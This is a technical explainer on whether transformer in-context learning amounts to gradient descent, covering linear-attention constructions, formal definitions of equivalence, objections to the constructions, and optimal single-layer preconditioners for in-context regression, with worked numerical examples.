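# Whether In-Context Learning Is Equivalent to Gradient Descent

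## What it would mean for the two to be equivalent

In-context learning is a language model's improvement at a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described it in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. Given a few dozen worked examples of a task, GPT-3 could often answer new cases correctly, and on most tasks it did better as the number of examples grew.

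Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network. A program computes how the error on some training examples would change with each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, but from 2022 onward several research groups argued that it is gradient descent. On their account, a transformer, the type of network used in GPT-3, runs gradient descent on the prompt's examples during its forward pass, the single computation from input to output. *Context Collapse* (2026) sets this proposal beside a competing Bayesian account, in which the model infers which hidden task produced the examples. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) still treats the question as unsettled, even for the simple mathematical functions on which researchers report that in-context learning succeeds.

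Some of this disagreement is about what happens inside transformers, and some of it is about what the word "is" commits anyone to.

### One set of examples, two uses

Here is a shortened form of the prompt with which Brown and colleagues illustrated the idea, as *The Prompt Report* (2024) reproduces it:

```
Translate English to French:
sea otter => loutre de mer
peppermint => menthe poivrée
cheese =>
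```

The first line states the task, the next two are examples, and the last is the query, which the model should complete with "fromage". This is a few-shot prompt; without the two examples, it would be zero-shot. The model's weights don't change, so the prompt has no lasting effect on the model.

Fine-tuning puts the same two pairs to a different use. An engineer gives the model "sea otter =>" on its own, measures how far the model's prediction lies from the right answer, does the same for "peppermint =>", and averages the two errors. One step of gradient descent then replaces the original weights $\Theta_0$ with

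$$\Theta_1 = \Theta_0 - \eta\,\nabla_{\Theta}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{J}\big(M_{\Theta_0}(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $M_{\Theta_0}$ is the model with its original weights, $(x_i, y_i)$ are the $N$ examples, $\mathcal{J}$ is the loss (the measure of error) and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. After one or more such steps the engineer gives the changed model "cheese =>" with no examples in front of it. In practice fine-tuning takes thousands of examples, but two are enough to fix the comparison: a frozen model that has the examples in its prompt, against an altered model that has only the query.

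Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from such a prompt or recognises one from its training. A model that can already translate into French may need the pairs only to indicate that it should do so. In that case the examples select a skill the model already has, which differs from what most people mean by training on them.

### The formulas

A transformer represents each piece of text, or token, as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention is the operation by which the vector at one position draws on the vectors at others. The layer multiplies each vector by weight matrices to obtain a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. In the standard form, which comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the output for a query is a weighted sum of the values:

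$$\sum_i \frac{\exp(k_i\cdot q/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_j \exp(k_j\cdot q/\sqrt{d_k})}\; v_i .$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The fraction is the softmax, which turns the inner products of keys and query into positive weights that sum to one. Linear attention omits it and weights each value by the plain inner product:

$$\sum_i (k_i\cdot q)\,v_i \;=\; \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\,q .$$

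Much of the theory concerns linear attention because of the form of the right-hand side. If the sum runs over the examples in the prompt, the bracket is a matrix that depends only on the examples, and the layer applies that matrix to the query. A linear model fitted to the examples would have the same form. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) builds its argument on this resemblance and departs from the standard attention layer only in dropping the softmax.

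The learning problem in most of this work is linear regression. A linear model predicts $Wx$ for an input $x$, and its least-squares loss on $N$ examples, with the resulting gradient step, is

$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i-y_i\rVert^2,\qquad \Delta W=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i-y_i)\,x_i^{\top}.$$

If two examples have inputs 1 and 2 and targets 2 and 4, the right weight is 2. Starting from zero, the gradient is $-5$, and a step with $\eta=0.1$ moves the weight to 0.5. Each later step removes a quarter of the remaining error, so the weight moves to 0.875, then to about 1.16, and approaches 2 without reaching it.

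With several inputs a single step size may suit none of them well. Suppose the inputs have variance 100 in one direction and 1 in another. A step size of 0.01 corrects the first direction at once and removes only one per cent of the error in the second; a step size above 0.02 makes the first direction diverge. Preconditioned gradient descent avoids the trouble by multiplying the gradient by a matrix $A$ before taking the step:

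$$w_{\ell+1}=w_\ell-A_\ell\,\nabla L(w_\ell).$$

With 0.01 and 1 on the diagonal of $A$, one step corrects the error in both directions. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) analyses linear transformers in this form, with one matrix $A_\ell$ for each layer. Plain gradient descent is the special case in which $A_\ell$ is a multiple of the identity matrix.

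Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights to the sum of squared errors, and a formula gives the minimum directly:

$$\min_w \sum_i (w^{\top}x_i-y_i)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,\qquad w^{*}=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $y$ lists the targets. In the small example above $w^{*}=10/(5+\lambda)$, which is 2 without a penalty (ordinary least squares) and about 1.67 with $\lambda=1$. As Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, explain, ridge regression is also the best possible predictor when the true weights come from a Gaussian distribution with variance $\tau^2$, the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\lambda=\sigma^2/\tau^2$. It is therefore the answer that a well-trained network ought to approach on such data, by whatever route.

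One step of preconditioned gradient descent from zero gives $w=\frac{1}{N}A\,X^{\top}y$. If $A$ equals $N(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}$, a matrix computed afresh from each prompt, that step is exact ridge regression. The claim that a transformer performs preconditioned gradient descent is therefore definite only if $A$ is fixed in advance in the transformer's weights, or if there is some other limit on how it may depend on the prompt.

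### A formal definition

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, offer a definition that makes the comparison exact. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be an algorithm that takes a set of examples $S=\{S_1,\dots,S_N\}$ and the original weights $\Theta_0$ and returns updated weights $\Theta_S$. Then $\mathcal{A}$ is equivalent to in-context learning if and only if

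$$M_{\Theta_0}(S_1\circ S_2\circ\dots\circ S_N\circ x)=M_{\Theta_S}(x)$$

for all examples and all queries $x$ that belong to the task. The small circle means that one piece of text follows another, with a separator such as a line break.

The updated weights depend on the examples and the original weights but not on the query, so the same weights $\Theta_S$ must work for "cheese", "plush giraffe" and anything else someone might want translated into French. Without this condition, the definition would be nearly trivial to satisfy, because for any single query, some change to the weights will usually reproduce the output that the prompt produced. A separate change for each query would copy the model's answers one at a time without capturing anything the model had learned from the examples about the task as a whole.

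A language model outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and the equation also requires all of these probabilities to match. Two models that both give "fromage" the highest probability, one at 90 per cent and the other at 60, do not satisfy it. Experiments can only measure how closely it holds.

Shen and colleagues call this "algorithmic equivalence", which is slightly misleading because the equation compares only the outputs, not how each side computes them. A transformer could satisfy it by using the ridge formula, provided that $\mathcal{A}$ reaches the same answer. The definition is therefore better for refuting a claim of equivalence than for proving one. If the outputs differ, the model is not running the proposed algorithm, but this rules out only the version the experimenter specified, with its particular loss, learning rate and number of steps.

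### What a comparison can match

Outputs are the easiest thing to compare. Akyürek and colleagues give two learning procedures the same examples and average the squared difference between their predictions on new inputs. They state that this measures agreement regardless of which algorithm produced the predictions. By this measure, gradient descent run to convergence would perfectly match the closed-form solution to the same least-squares problem.

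Changing the data is a harder test, because procedures that agree on familiar inputs may disagree on others. Von Oswald and colleagues compared how sensitive the predictions of a trained transformer and of gradient descent are to changes in the query input. They also tested both procedures on inputs from a wider range than the transformer was trained on. *The Illusion of Replacement* cites an experiment of this type in which transformers trained for least-squares regression failed when the distribution of prompts shifted, although a true least-squares solver would have succeeded. Another test is to shuffle the examples, since a gradient step that averages over all of them gives the same result in any order. Shen and colleagues base much of their case against equivalence on this test.

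Other researchers compare what happens inside the network. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) takes an attention layer's output on a zero-shot prompt as a baseline, then measures how that output changes when examples are added to the prompt and when the model is fine-tuned on them instead. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two changes. A high score means that both methods move the output in roughly the same direction, but it doesn't measure how far each one moves it or explain why.

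The most ambitious comparison is of the procedure, step by step. Gradient descent and the ridge formula both need certain intermediate quantities, such as the product $X^{\top}y$, and Akyürek and colleagues trained small auxiliary networks, known as probes, to recover them from a transformer's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the transformer uses it. Von Oswald and colleagues instead compared the trained weights with weights worked out by hand for one gradient step because, as they point out, two models can match in their predictions and sensitivities and still run different algorithms.

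### Whose weights descend

A claim of equivalence must also specify which weights gradient descent updates, and the literature has two candidates. In the regression studies, they are the weights of an implicit model, usually a small linear regression, which the transformer is supposed to fit while its own weights stay fixed. In the main experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, the implicit model has ten inputs and one output, so it has ten weights, and its gradient is the one-line formula given above. The other candidate is the transformer's own weights. Their gradient is computed back through every layer, and in GPT-3 it would have 175 billion entries. Deutch and colleagues, who call the claim about the transformer's own weights the strong correspondence, object that the two uses of "gradient descent" are incompatible and that results about the small model don't support claims about the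 large one. They are right, and ignoring this distinction causes a good deal of confusion.

Shen and colleagues give a second definition to cover the implicit model. It uses the same equation, but the algorithm may change only a designated part $W_0$ of the transformer's weights. This assumes that the implicit model occupies an identifiable block of weights, whereas Akyürek and colleagues describe it as encoded in the transformer's activations, the temporary vectors of a single forward pass. If they are right, fine-tuning a block of weights may be the wrong experiment, and its failure would be weaker evidence against equivalence.

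### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is about expressivity. It holds that, for a given well-defined task, some setting of a transformer's weights makes its forward pass equal to gradient descent. Shen and colleagues state this as their Hypothesis 2, which allows the descent to be on the whole model or on part of it. One can prove the claim mathematically by writing down such weights.

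A stronger claim is that training finds such weights. The training in question uses an in-context objective, which means that the network practises directly on sequences of input-output pairs from one family of tasks. For regression the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i}\big(f(x_i)-T_\theta(x_1,f(x_1),\dots,x_i)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $T_\theta$ is the transformer and each sequence comes from a freshly drawn function $f$. Shen and colleagues file such trained networks under Hypothesis 2 together with the hand-built ones. It is better to keep them apart, as Ahn and colleagues do when they observe that gradient descent requires specific parameter settings and that it is unclear in advance whether training will reach them.

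The strongest claim is about the language models people actually use. Shen and colleagues hypothesize (Hypothesis 1) that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent for any transformer weights that result from pretraining on unlabelled data, and for any well-defined task. In this pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text. The text isn't arranged as input-output pairs followed by a query, and nobody selects it to train the model on the task it will later be tested on. A network trained only on regression sequences, by contrast, is trained directly to solve regression.

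The first claim does not imply the others. For example, any laptop can run bubble sort, a slow method that orders a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items, but this does not show that a spreadsheet on that laptop uses bubble sort to alphabetize a column of names. The laptop can also run a dozen other methods that would produce the same column. To find out which method the spreadsheet uses, one would have to read the program or time it on lists chosen so that the methods' running times differ.

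Transformers are in the same position, which Akyürek and colleagues proved by constructing weights with which a transformer takes a gradient step on a regression problem, and other weights with which it updates the exact ridge solution one example at a time. For inputs with $d$ entries, the gradient construction needs internal vectors whose size grows in proportion to $d$, and the ridge construction needs vectors whose size grows with $d^2$. Both need only a fixed number of layers per step. The constructions show that a transformer can implement either algorithm, so they aren't evidence about which one a trained transformer runs. Akyürek and colleagues say that trained networks might implement something else.

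Hypothesis 1 is a universal claim, so a single pretrained model and a single task could refute it. Shen and colleagues concede that it may be too strong and that a more reasonable version would restrict the tasks or the number of examples, though they do not know which restrictions to use. Refuting the universal claim would not rule out that some language models do something close to gradient descent on some tasks, but nobody can test that possibility until someone specifies the models and tasks.

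## An attention layer built by hand to take one gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues proved the expressivity claim for linear regression with a construction small enough to check by hand. They wrote down weights that make a single linear attention layer take one step of gradient descent.

It rests on a slightly unusual way of looking at a gradient step. Training normally changes a model's weights and leaves the data alone. If a step changes $W$ to $W+\Delta W$, the model's error on an example becomes

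$$(W+\Delta W)x_i-y_i \;=\; Wx_i-(y_i-\Delta W x_i).$$

The right-hand side gives the same error by keeping the old weights and subtracting $\Delta W x_i$ from the target. A transformer cannot change its weights during a forward pass, but each layer changes the vectors that pass through it, so a layer can take the gradient step by changing the targets instead.

### The tokens and the matrices

Each example occupies one token, a vector $e_i=(x_i,y_i)$ that lists the input and then the target. The query token is $(x_q,\,-W_0x_q)$, where $W_0$ is the weight of the implicit model before the step. The minus sign matters later. As in any transformer, the layer adds the result of attention to the vector already at each position, after multiplying it by a projection matrix $P$:

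$$e_j\;\leftarrow\;e_j+P\sum_{i=1}^{N}(k_i\cdot q_j)\,v_i,\qquad k_i=W_Ke_i,\quad q_j=W_Qe_j,\quad v_i=W_Ve_i.$$

Von Oswald and colleagues choose

$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\W_0&-I\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\frac{\eta}{N}\,I,$$

where $I$ is an identity matrix of whatever size fits. The key and query matrices keep the input and erase the target, so $k_i\cdot q_j$ is simply the inner product of two inputs. The value matrix turns each example into $(0,\;W_0x_i-y_i)$, which holds the starting model's error on that example. The layer therefore leaves the input part of the query token alone and adds to its lower part

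$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i-y_i)\,x_i^{\top}x_q\;=\;-\Delta W\,x_q ,$$

where $\Delta W$ is the gradient step on the least-squares loss. No approximation enters anywhere.

The starting weight $W_0$ is in the value matrix, but the updated weight $W_0+\Delta W$ need not appear anywhere in the network. It is visible only through its effect on the tokens.

### The same answer by two routes

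We can reuse the earlier regression examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), with a starting weight of 0, and add the query 3. The correct answer is 6, because each target is twice its input.

The gradient is −5, so one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.5 and a prediction of 1.5 for the query. A step size of 0.4 gives a weight of 2 and a prediction of 6.

By the attention route, no weight changes. The tokens are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 0), and the layer computes the following.

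| Example | Key | Value | Key × query | Value × key × query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | −2 | 3 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | 2 | −4 | 6 | −24 |

The last column adds up to −30. With a step size of 0.1 and two examples, $P$ multiplies this by 0.05, which gives −1.5. With a step size of 0.4, the factor is 0.2 and the result is −6. Reversing the signs gives 1.5 and 6, as before.

A step size of 0.4 gives the exact answer only because of the inputs chosen here. For one-dimensional data, a single step reaches the solution when the step size is the reciprocal of the average squared input, which is 2.5 in this example. If the second example is replaced with (3, 6), which lies on the same line, the average becomes 5, and the same layer moves the weight to 4 and answers 12. A method that solved the regression problem outright would still answer 6, so the layer's mistake is a sign of gradient descent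 with a fixed step size.

### The sign at read-out

The layer subtracts $\Delta W x_j$ from the lower entry of every token. This is right for the examples, because their targets should shrink by whatever the model has now learned to predict. After the step of 0.1, the remaining targets are 1.5 and 3. The prediction for the query, however, should increase by $\Delta W x_q$. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore store the prediction with its sign reversed and multiply it by −1 at the end, using the final projection that transformers usually have.

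A starting weight of 1 shows why the query token holds the negative of the initial prediction. That prediction is 3, so the token is (3, −3). The errors are −1 and −2, and attention adds −0.75 to the lower entry, making it −3.75. Flipping the sign gives a prediction of 3.75. A gradient step gives the same result, because it moves the weight from 1 to 1.25, and 1.25 × 3 = 3.75. If the token had held +3, the layer would have produced 2.25, moving the prediction away from the answer.

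The remaining departure from ordinary attention is that the sum runs over the examples only, whereas a transformer would normally let the query token attend to itself too. Including the query would not change the result with a starting weight of 0, because the query's lower entry is 0 and so is its value. With a starting weight of 1, it would add 2.7 to the result, which would then no longer match the gradient step.

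Each repeat of the layer takes another gradient step. A second copy starts with the targets 1.5 and 3, adds −1.125 to the query's entry of −1.5, and reads out 2.625. This is three times 0.875, the weight after two steps of ordinary gradient descent. The second layer's sum must exclude the query whatever the starting weight, because the query's lower entry is no longer 0.

### One example at a time

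Akyürek and colleagues reached a similar theorem by a longer route, with parts closer to those of a standard transformer. Inputs and targets arrive as separate tokens, as they would in text, and the network updates its weight on a single example. With the penalty on large weights set to zero, the update is

$$w'=w-2\alpha\,x_i\,(w^{\top}x_i-y_i),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and the 2 comes from a squared error without the usual half.

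The construction computes the update with a chain of nine elementary operations, one per layer. The first copies $x_1$ into the token that holds $y_1$. Later ones compute the prediction $w^{\top}x_1$, subtract $y_1$, multiply the error by $x_1$ and write the updated weights $w'$ into the token. The last two copy $w'$ to the token of the next input and multiply the two to get a prediction. Attention, with its softmax, only moves or averages data. The feed-forward part of each layer, a small network that acts on each token separately, does the arithmetic.

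Multiplying two numbers there takes some ingenuity, because the feed-forward part can only add its inputs in fixed proportions and bend the result with a curve. The curve in question, GeLU, is nearly quadratic close to zero, so

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\,\big(\mathrm{GeLU}(a+b)-\mathrm{GeLU}(a)-\mathrm{GeLU}(b)\big)\approx ab .$$

For 0.1 and 0.2, this gives 0.0195 instead of the true product, 0.02. The network can reduce the error to the limit of the machine's precision by scaling the numbers down first and scaling the result back up afterwards.

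On the running example with $\alpha=0.1$, the first example moves the weight from 0 to 0.4, and the second moves it to 1.68, so the prediction for 3 is 5.04. These sequential updates differ from the batch step of von Oswald and colleagues, and their result generally depends on the order of the examples. If the second target were 5 instead of 4, the final weight would be 2.08 in the original order and 2 in the reverse order.

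In this construction the updated weight does appear explicitly, as entries in a token's vector, so a probe could find it. But a full pass through the data needs a number of layers proportional to the number of examples. Akyürek and colleagues trained their networks on prompts of forty pairs, for which the construction as written would need well over a hundred layers. The deepest network they tried had sixteen, so their networks aren't carrying out this procedure step by step on all forty examples.

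### What the exact result covers

The one-layer construction exactly reproduces a gradient step if the attention is linear, each token already contains both an input and its target, and the implicit model is linear.

The pairing of inputs with targets in single tokens is the easiest of these assumptions to relax. Von Oswald and colleagues show that a preceding attention layer, with or without the softmax, can build the joined tokens from alternating inputs and targets. Each token carries a code for its position, which the layer uses to copy each target into the token before it. Models like GPT-3 cannot copy backwards in this way, since each position draws only on those before it. They can instead copy the input forward into the target's token, which is the first operation in Akyürek and colleagues' chain. Pairing is harder in real text, because an input such as "sea otter" and its translation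 each spread over several tokens.

The implicit model can be nonlinear if a feed-forward network first transforms each input $x$ into features $m(x)$. The attention layer then takes a gradient step on $\lVert W m(x_i)-y_i\rVert^2$, averaged over the examples, and the fitted function can curve as much as the features do. The prompt changes only $W$, because the transformer's own weights fix the function $m$. This is like fine-tuning only the last layer of a network.

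The matrices are also specific to squared error. Its gradient contains the error $W_0x_i-y_i$, which a matrix can compute. The gradient of the absolute error would need only the sign of that error, which no choice of $W_V$ can produce. The layer therefore implements one particular update rule and cannot be given a different loss.

### The factor 1/N

Shen and colleagues doubt that weights of this kind could exist in a real language model. Their first objection is that $P=\frac{\eta}{N}I$ puts the number of examples, $N$, into the transformer's fixed weights. A layer built for two examples has the wrong $P$ for three, and with no examples the formula divides by zero. They also say that no one has explained how a model would arrive at the right value.

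With a fixed $P$, the layer still takes a gradient step for any number of examples, but on the summed error instead of the average. The step has the right direction but grows with the length of the prompt. In the running example, ten copies of each example would move the weight from 0 to 5, far past the correct value of 2. Most of von Oswald and colleagues' experiments used prompts of exactly ten examples, so a fixed $P$ worked well enough. A language model must handle prompts of any length, so the objection applies to it as long as the attention is linear.

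Standard attention applies a softmax, which makes the weights on the examples add up to one however many there are, so the layer takes a weighted average. With the examples (1, 2) and (−1, −2) and again the query 3, a gradient step of 0.1 from zero predicts 0.6. If we put the 0.1 into the query matrix, remove the factor $P$ and apply softmax, the layer gives weights of about 0.65 and 0.35 to the values −2 and 2, and reads out 0.583. If the prompt contains each example twice, the softmax layer's output is still 0.583, whereas the output of the linear layer with its old $P$ doubles to 1.2. With an empty prompt, the prediction stays at 0, because a softmax layer normally lets the query attend to itself, and with a starting weight of 0 that contributes nothing.

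This works less well on the original examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), where the softmax layer returns 3.15 instead of 1.5. Most of that is the average target, 3. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest removing this kind of offset by subtracting the output of a second attention head (a parallel attention computation in the same layer). But if the two heads have scores of opposite sign, half the difference between their outputs is only 0.15. Adding the same amount to every score leaves softmax weights unchanged, so the outputs depend only on how far each input lies from the average input. This isn't a problem when the inputs are centred on zero, and in von Oswald and colleagues' experiments they were drawn from a range centred on zero.

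Theory gives the same condition for long prompts. Softmax attention reweights the tokens by an exponential of their inner product with the query, and for Gaussian tokens this shifts the average by an amount linear in the query. Boursier and Boyer (2025), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, use this to show that on an infinitely long prompt of Gaussian tokens centred on zero, softmax attention equals linear attention with the $1/N$ included. They also bound the gap at finite length, which shrinks as a power of the number of tokens. That power can be small, so the prompt may have to be very long before the gap closes to a small value. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) proves a similar equivalence in the infinite limit for a somewhat wider class of layers.

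The results for shorter prompts are less simple. According to *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), which studies classification, a softmax layer can take a gradient step on a model that compares inputs by their distance, but the step size depends on where the query lies relative to the examples. This is hard to reconcile with Shen and colleagues' definition of equivalence, which requires one set of updated weights to serve every query. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) proves that enough softmax heads, together with linear layers, can approximate a gradient step on a convex loss to any desired accuracy if the inputs are bounded. Softmax attention can therefore still express a gradient step, though this construction is approximate and uses more components than one linear head. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) reports that trained softmax layers with several heads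 also come close to a corrected form of the gradient step.

### Counting zeros

Shen and colleagues' other main objection is that the matrices contain implausibly many zeros. They take LLaMA, a language model with seven billion weights whose token vectors have 4,096 entries, and suppose that $x$ and $y$ are each that size. $W_K$ and $W_Q$ would then be 8,192 by 8,192, with 4,096 ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so more than 99.99 per cent of their entries would be zero. $W_V$ would be about 75 per cent zeros if every entry of $W_0$ were non-zero. They counted the entries in LLaMA itself that fall below various small thresholds and found far fewer than the construction requires.

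The measurement is sound, but it tests very little. The reply here is an inference from the algebra, not a published rebuttal. The zeros come from writing the input in the first half of the vector and the target in the second, and nothing obliges a trained network to keep them in separate coordinates. Take tokens with two entries and rotate the axes by 45 degrees. The key matrix changes as follows:

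$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\[2pt]\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

Three-quarters of the entries in the first matrix are zero, while the second has no zeros. If we also rotate the tokens and the other matrices, every inner product stays the same, and so does the prediction. Von Oswald and colleagues make a related point when they note that their weights are not unique, because only the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^{\top}W_Q$ affect the result.

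Rank, the number of independent directions that a matrix passes on, is the fairer test because it does not change under rotation. Both small matrices have rank 1. The large key matrix that Shen and colleagues describe has rank 4,096 out of a possible 8,192, so a matrix that looks almost empty by their count passes on half of all directions. A proper search of LLaMA would look for heads in which $W_K^{\top}W_Q$ acts as a multiple of the identity on some set of directions and vanishes on the rest, while $PW_V$ reads and writes the target along other directions. Such a search could well find none. Rank also limits a head whose keys have $m$ entries to implicit models with at most $m$ inputs.

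Shen and colleagues add that real models never settle on one set of weights. They followed GPT-J, another pretrained language model, through part of its training and found that its attention weights kept drifting while its in-context accuracy at sorting news articles by topic hardly changed. They conclude that a proof for a single choice of weights is not enough. It is fair to demand more of anyone who claims that language models learn this way, but the drift alone is not evidence against the construction. Rotations and rescalings give the construction infinitely many equivalent forms, and an average change in the weights could reflect movement either among those forms or away from them.

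## What one attention layer learns from different regression data

The hand-built layer shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would produce them. Researchers have worked out exactly which weights are best for a single linear attention layer on several kinds of regression data. On most of these data, the best layer takes a gradient step, and the training data determine what kind of step it is. When the tasks don't average to zero, a layer that can only start its step from zero does badly.

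The training problem is the in-context objective in a simple form. For each prompt, a program draws a new task vector $w$, $n$ example inputs $x_i$ and a query input $x_q$, each with $d$ entries. It sets every target to $y_i=w^{\top}x_i$, sometimes with noise added. The layer receives the tokens $(x_i,y_i)$ and $(x_q,0)$ and returns a prediction $\hat y$. Training adjusts all its weights to reduce the loss

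$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y-w^{\top}x_q)^2\big],$$

where the average runs over tasks, examples and queries. As in the hand-built layer, the query token attends only to the examples.

### One plain step

Let every entry of the inputs and of the task vector be an independent Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance 1. Such data are isotropic, which means that no direction differs from any other. For this case Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, prove that any weights which minimise the loss make the layer predict

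$$\hat y=\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,x_i^{\top}x_q .$$

This is one step of plain gradient descent from a weight of zero, on the squared error summed over the examples. Ahn and colleagues independently reached the same result for targets without noise. If we average the error instead of summing it, their step size is $n/(n+d+1)$.

For prompts with one input and two examples, the best step size is 0.5. Given the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the best layer therefore moves its weight from 0 to 2.5 and predicts 7.5 for the query 3, where the correct answer is 6. It overshoots because the step size is the best one on average over all prompts, and these two inputs are larger than standard Gaussian inputs tend to be.

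Even on average, one step of gradient descent leaves a good deal of error. With ten-dimensional inputs and ten noise-free examples, a layer that always predicts zero has an expected squared error of 10, and the best layer reduces this to about 5.2. Least squares would recover the task vector exactly from the same examples.

Mahankali and colleagues show that the loss equals a constant plus the expected squared distance between the weights implied by the layer's predictions and the ridge regression solution. Minimizing the loss therefore brings the layer as close as possible to ridge regression. But ridge regression requires the inverse of a matrix built from the inputs, and a single linear attention layer can only multiply and add. Since a gradient step is the closest the layer can get, the result depends on the layer's limitations as well as the data.

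### Why a gradient step comes out

The layer uses the examples only through sums of products of token entries. There are three kinds of these: products of two inputs, collected in $X^{\top}X$; products of an input and a target, in $X^{\top}y$; and products of two targets, in $y^{\top}y$. Multiplying out the layer's formula shows that it predicts $\hat y=x_q^{\top}u$ with

$$u=B\,X^{\top}X\,b\;+\;(cB+ab^{\top})\,X^{\top}y\;+\;c\,(y^{\top}y)\,a ,$$

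where the matrix $B$, the vectors $a$ and $b$ and the number $c$ come from the layer's weights. The middle term has the form of a preconditioned gradient step from zero. The other two have no place in gradient descent.

If we replace the task $w$ by $-w$ and reverse the sign of any noise, every target changes sign, and so does the correct answer. The middle term also changes sign, but the other two don't, because the first contains no targets and the last contains them twice. If $o$ is the error that the middle term would make alone and $e$ is what the other two terms add to the prediction, the squared error is $(o+e)^2$ on the original task and $(-o+e)^2$ on the reversed one. Their average is $o^2+e^2$.

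If $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely, the two extra terms can only increase the loss. For example, with $o=1$ and $e=0.5$, the squared errors are 2.25 and 0.25, which average 1.25. With the middle term alone, both squared errors would be 1. Setting $a$ and $b$ to zero removes the extra terms and still allows any matrix in front of $X^{\top}y$, so the best layer takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent.

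For isotropic data, Mahankali and colleagues use a second symmetry. Rotating all the inputs leaves the distribution of prompts unchanged, so the best matrix must act the same in every direction, which makes it a multiple of the identity. The layer's step is then plain gradient descent. The Kempner Institute's *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention* gives a similar reduction, in which a single parameter matrix is enough to approximate the layer's predictions well.

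### Inputs with unequal variances

Ahn and colleagues also treat Gaussian inputs whose variance differs between directions, with tasks that remain isotropic. If the variance in direction $i$ is $\lambda_i$, the best layer multiplies the gradient of the average error in that direction by

$$a_i=\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i+\frac1n\sum_k\lambda_k}.$$

If two inputs have variances 1 and 4 and there are ten examples, the second part of the denominator is $(1+4)/10=0.5$. The multipliers are $1/(1.1+0.5)=0.625$ and $1/(4.4+0.5)\approx0.204$.

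We can check this without the theorem. After one step from zero with multiplier $a_i$, the expected squared error from direction $i$ is

$$\lambda_i\Big[1-2a_i\lambda_i+a_i^2\Big(\tfrac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i^2+\tfrac{\lambda_i}{n}\sum_k\lambda_k\Big)\Big].$$

The last bracket is larger than $\lambda_i^2$ because the inputs in a short prompt vary around their true distribution. For the two directions here, the formula gives $1-2a+1.6a^2$ and $4(1-8a+19.6a^2)$. The first is smallest at $a=0.625$ and the second at $a\approx0.204$. These values match the theorem. The same formula gives the errors of some alternatives.

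| Method | Multiplier, variance 1 | Multiplier, variance 4 | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer zero | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Best plain gradient step | 0.213 | 0.213 | 1.39 |
| Exact inverse of the variances | 1 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Ahn and colleagues' preconditioner | 0.625 | 0.204 | 1.11 |
| Least squares | – | – | 0 |

With only ten examples, dividing by the true variances does worse than a plain step because it overshoots too often, though it would be ideal with an infinitely long prompt. The term $\frac1n\sum_k\lambda_k$ reduces this overshooting by shrinking the steps, and it approaches zero as the prompt grows. Ahn and colleagues compare it to a regulariser, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting a small sample too closely.

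Li, Rawat and Oymak (2024), in *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation*, give a more general formula that also allows noise and unequal variances in the tasks. If the inputs and tasks vary along the same directions, with task variance $\tau_i$ in direction $i$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, it becomes

$$a_i=\frac{n}{(n+1)\lambda_i+M/\tau_i},\qquad M=\sum_k\lambda_k\tau_k+\sigma^2 .$$

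The preconditioner therefore depends on which tasks are common in training as well as on the inputs. If both inputs have variance 1 but the task variances are 1 and 4, the multipliers are 0.625 and 0.816, so the layer takes a larger step in the direction where tasks vary more. Mahankali and colleagues study tasks whose variances are the reciprocals of the input variances, which makes the preconditioner exactly proportional to those reciprocals. For inputs with variances 1 and 4, the multipliers are then 0.769 and 0.192.

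The term $M/\tau_i$ acts much like the penalty in ridge regression, which is also heavier in directions where large weights are unlikely. The preconditioner therefore adjusts the gradient step's size in each direction to reflect which tasks were probable in training, which a Bayesian would call a prior. At least for one linear layer, the gradient-descent and Bayesian accounts are compatible.

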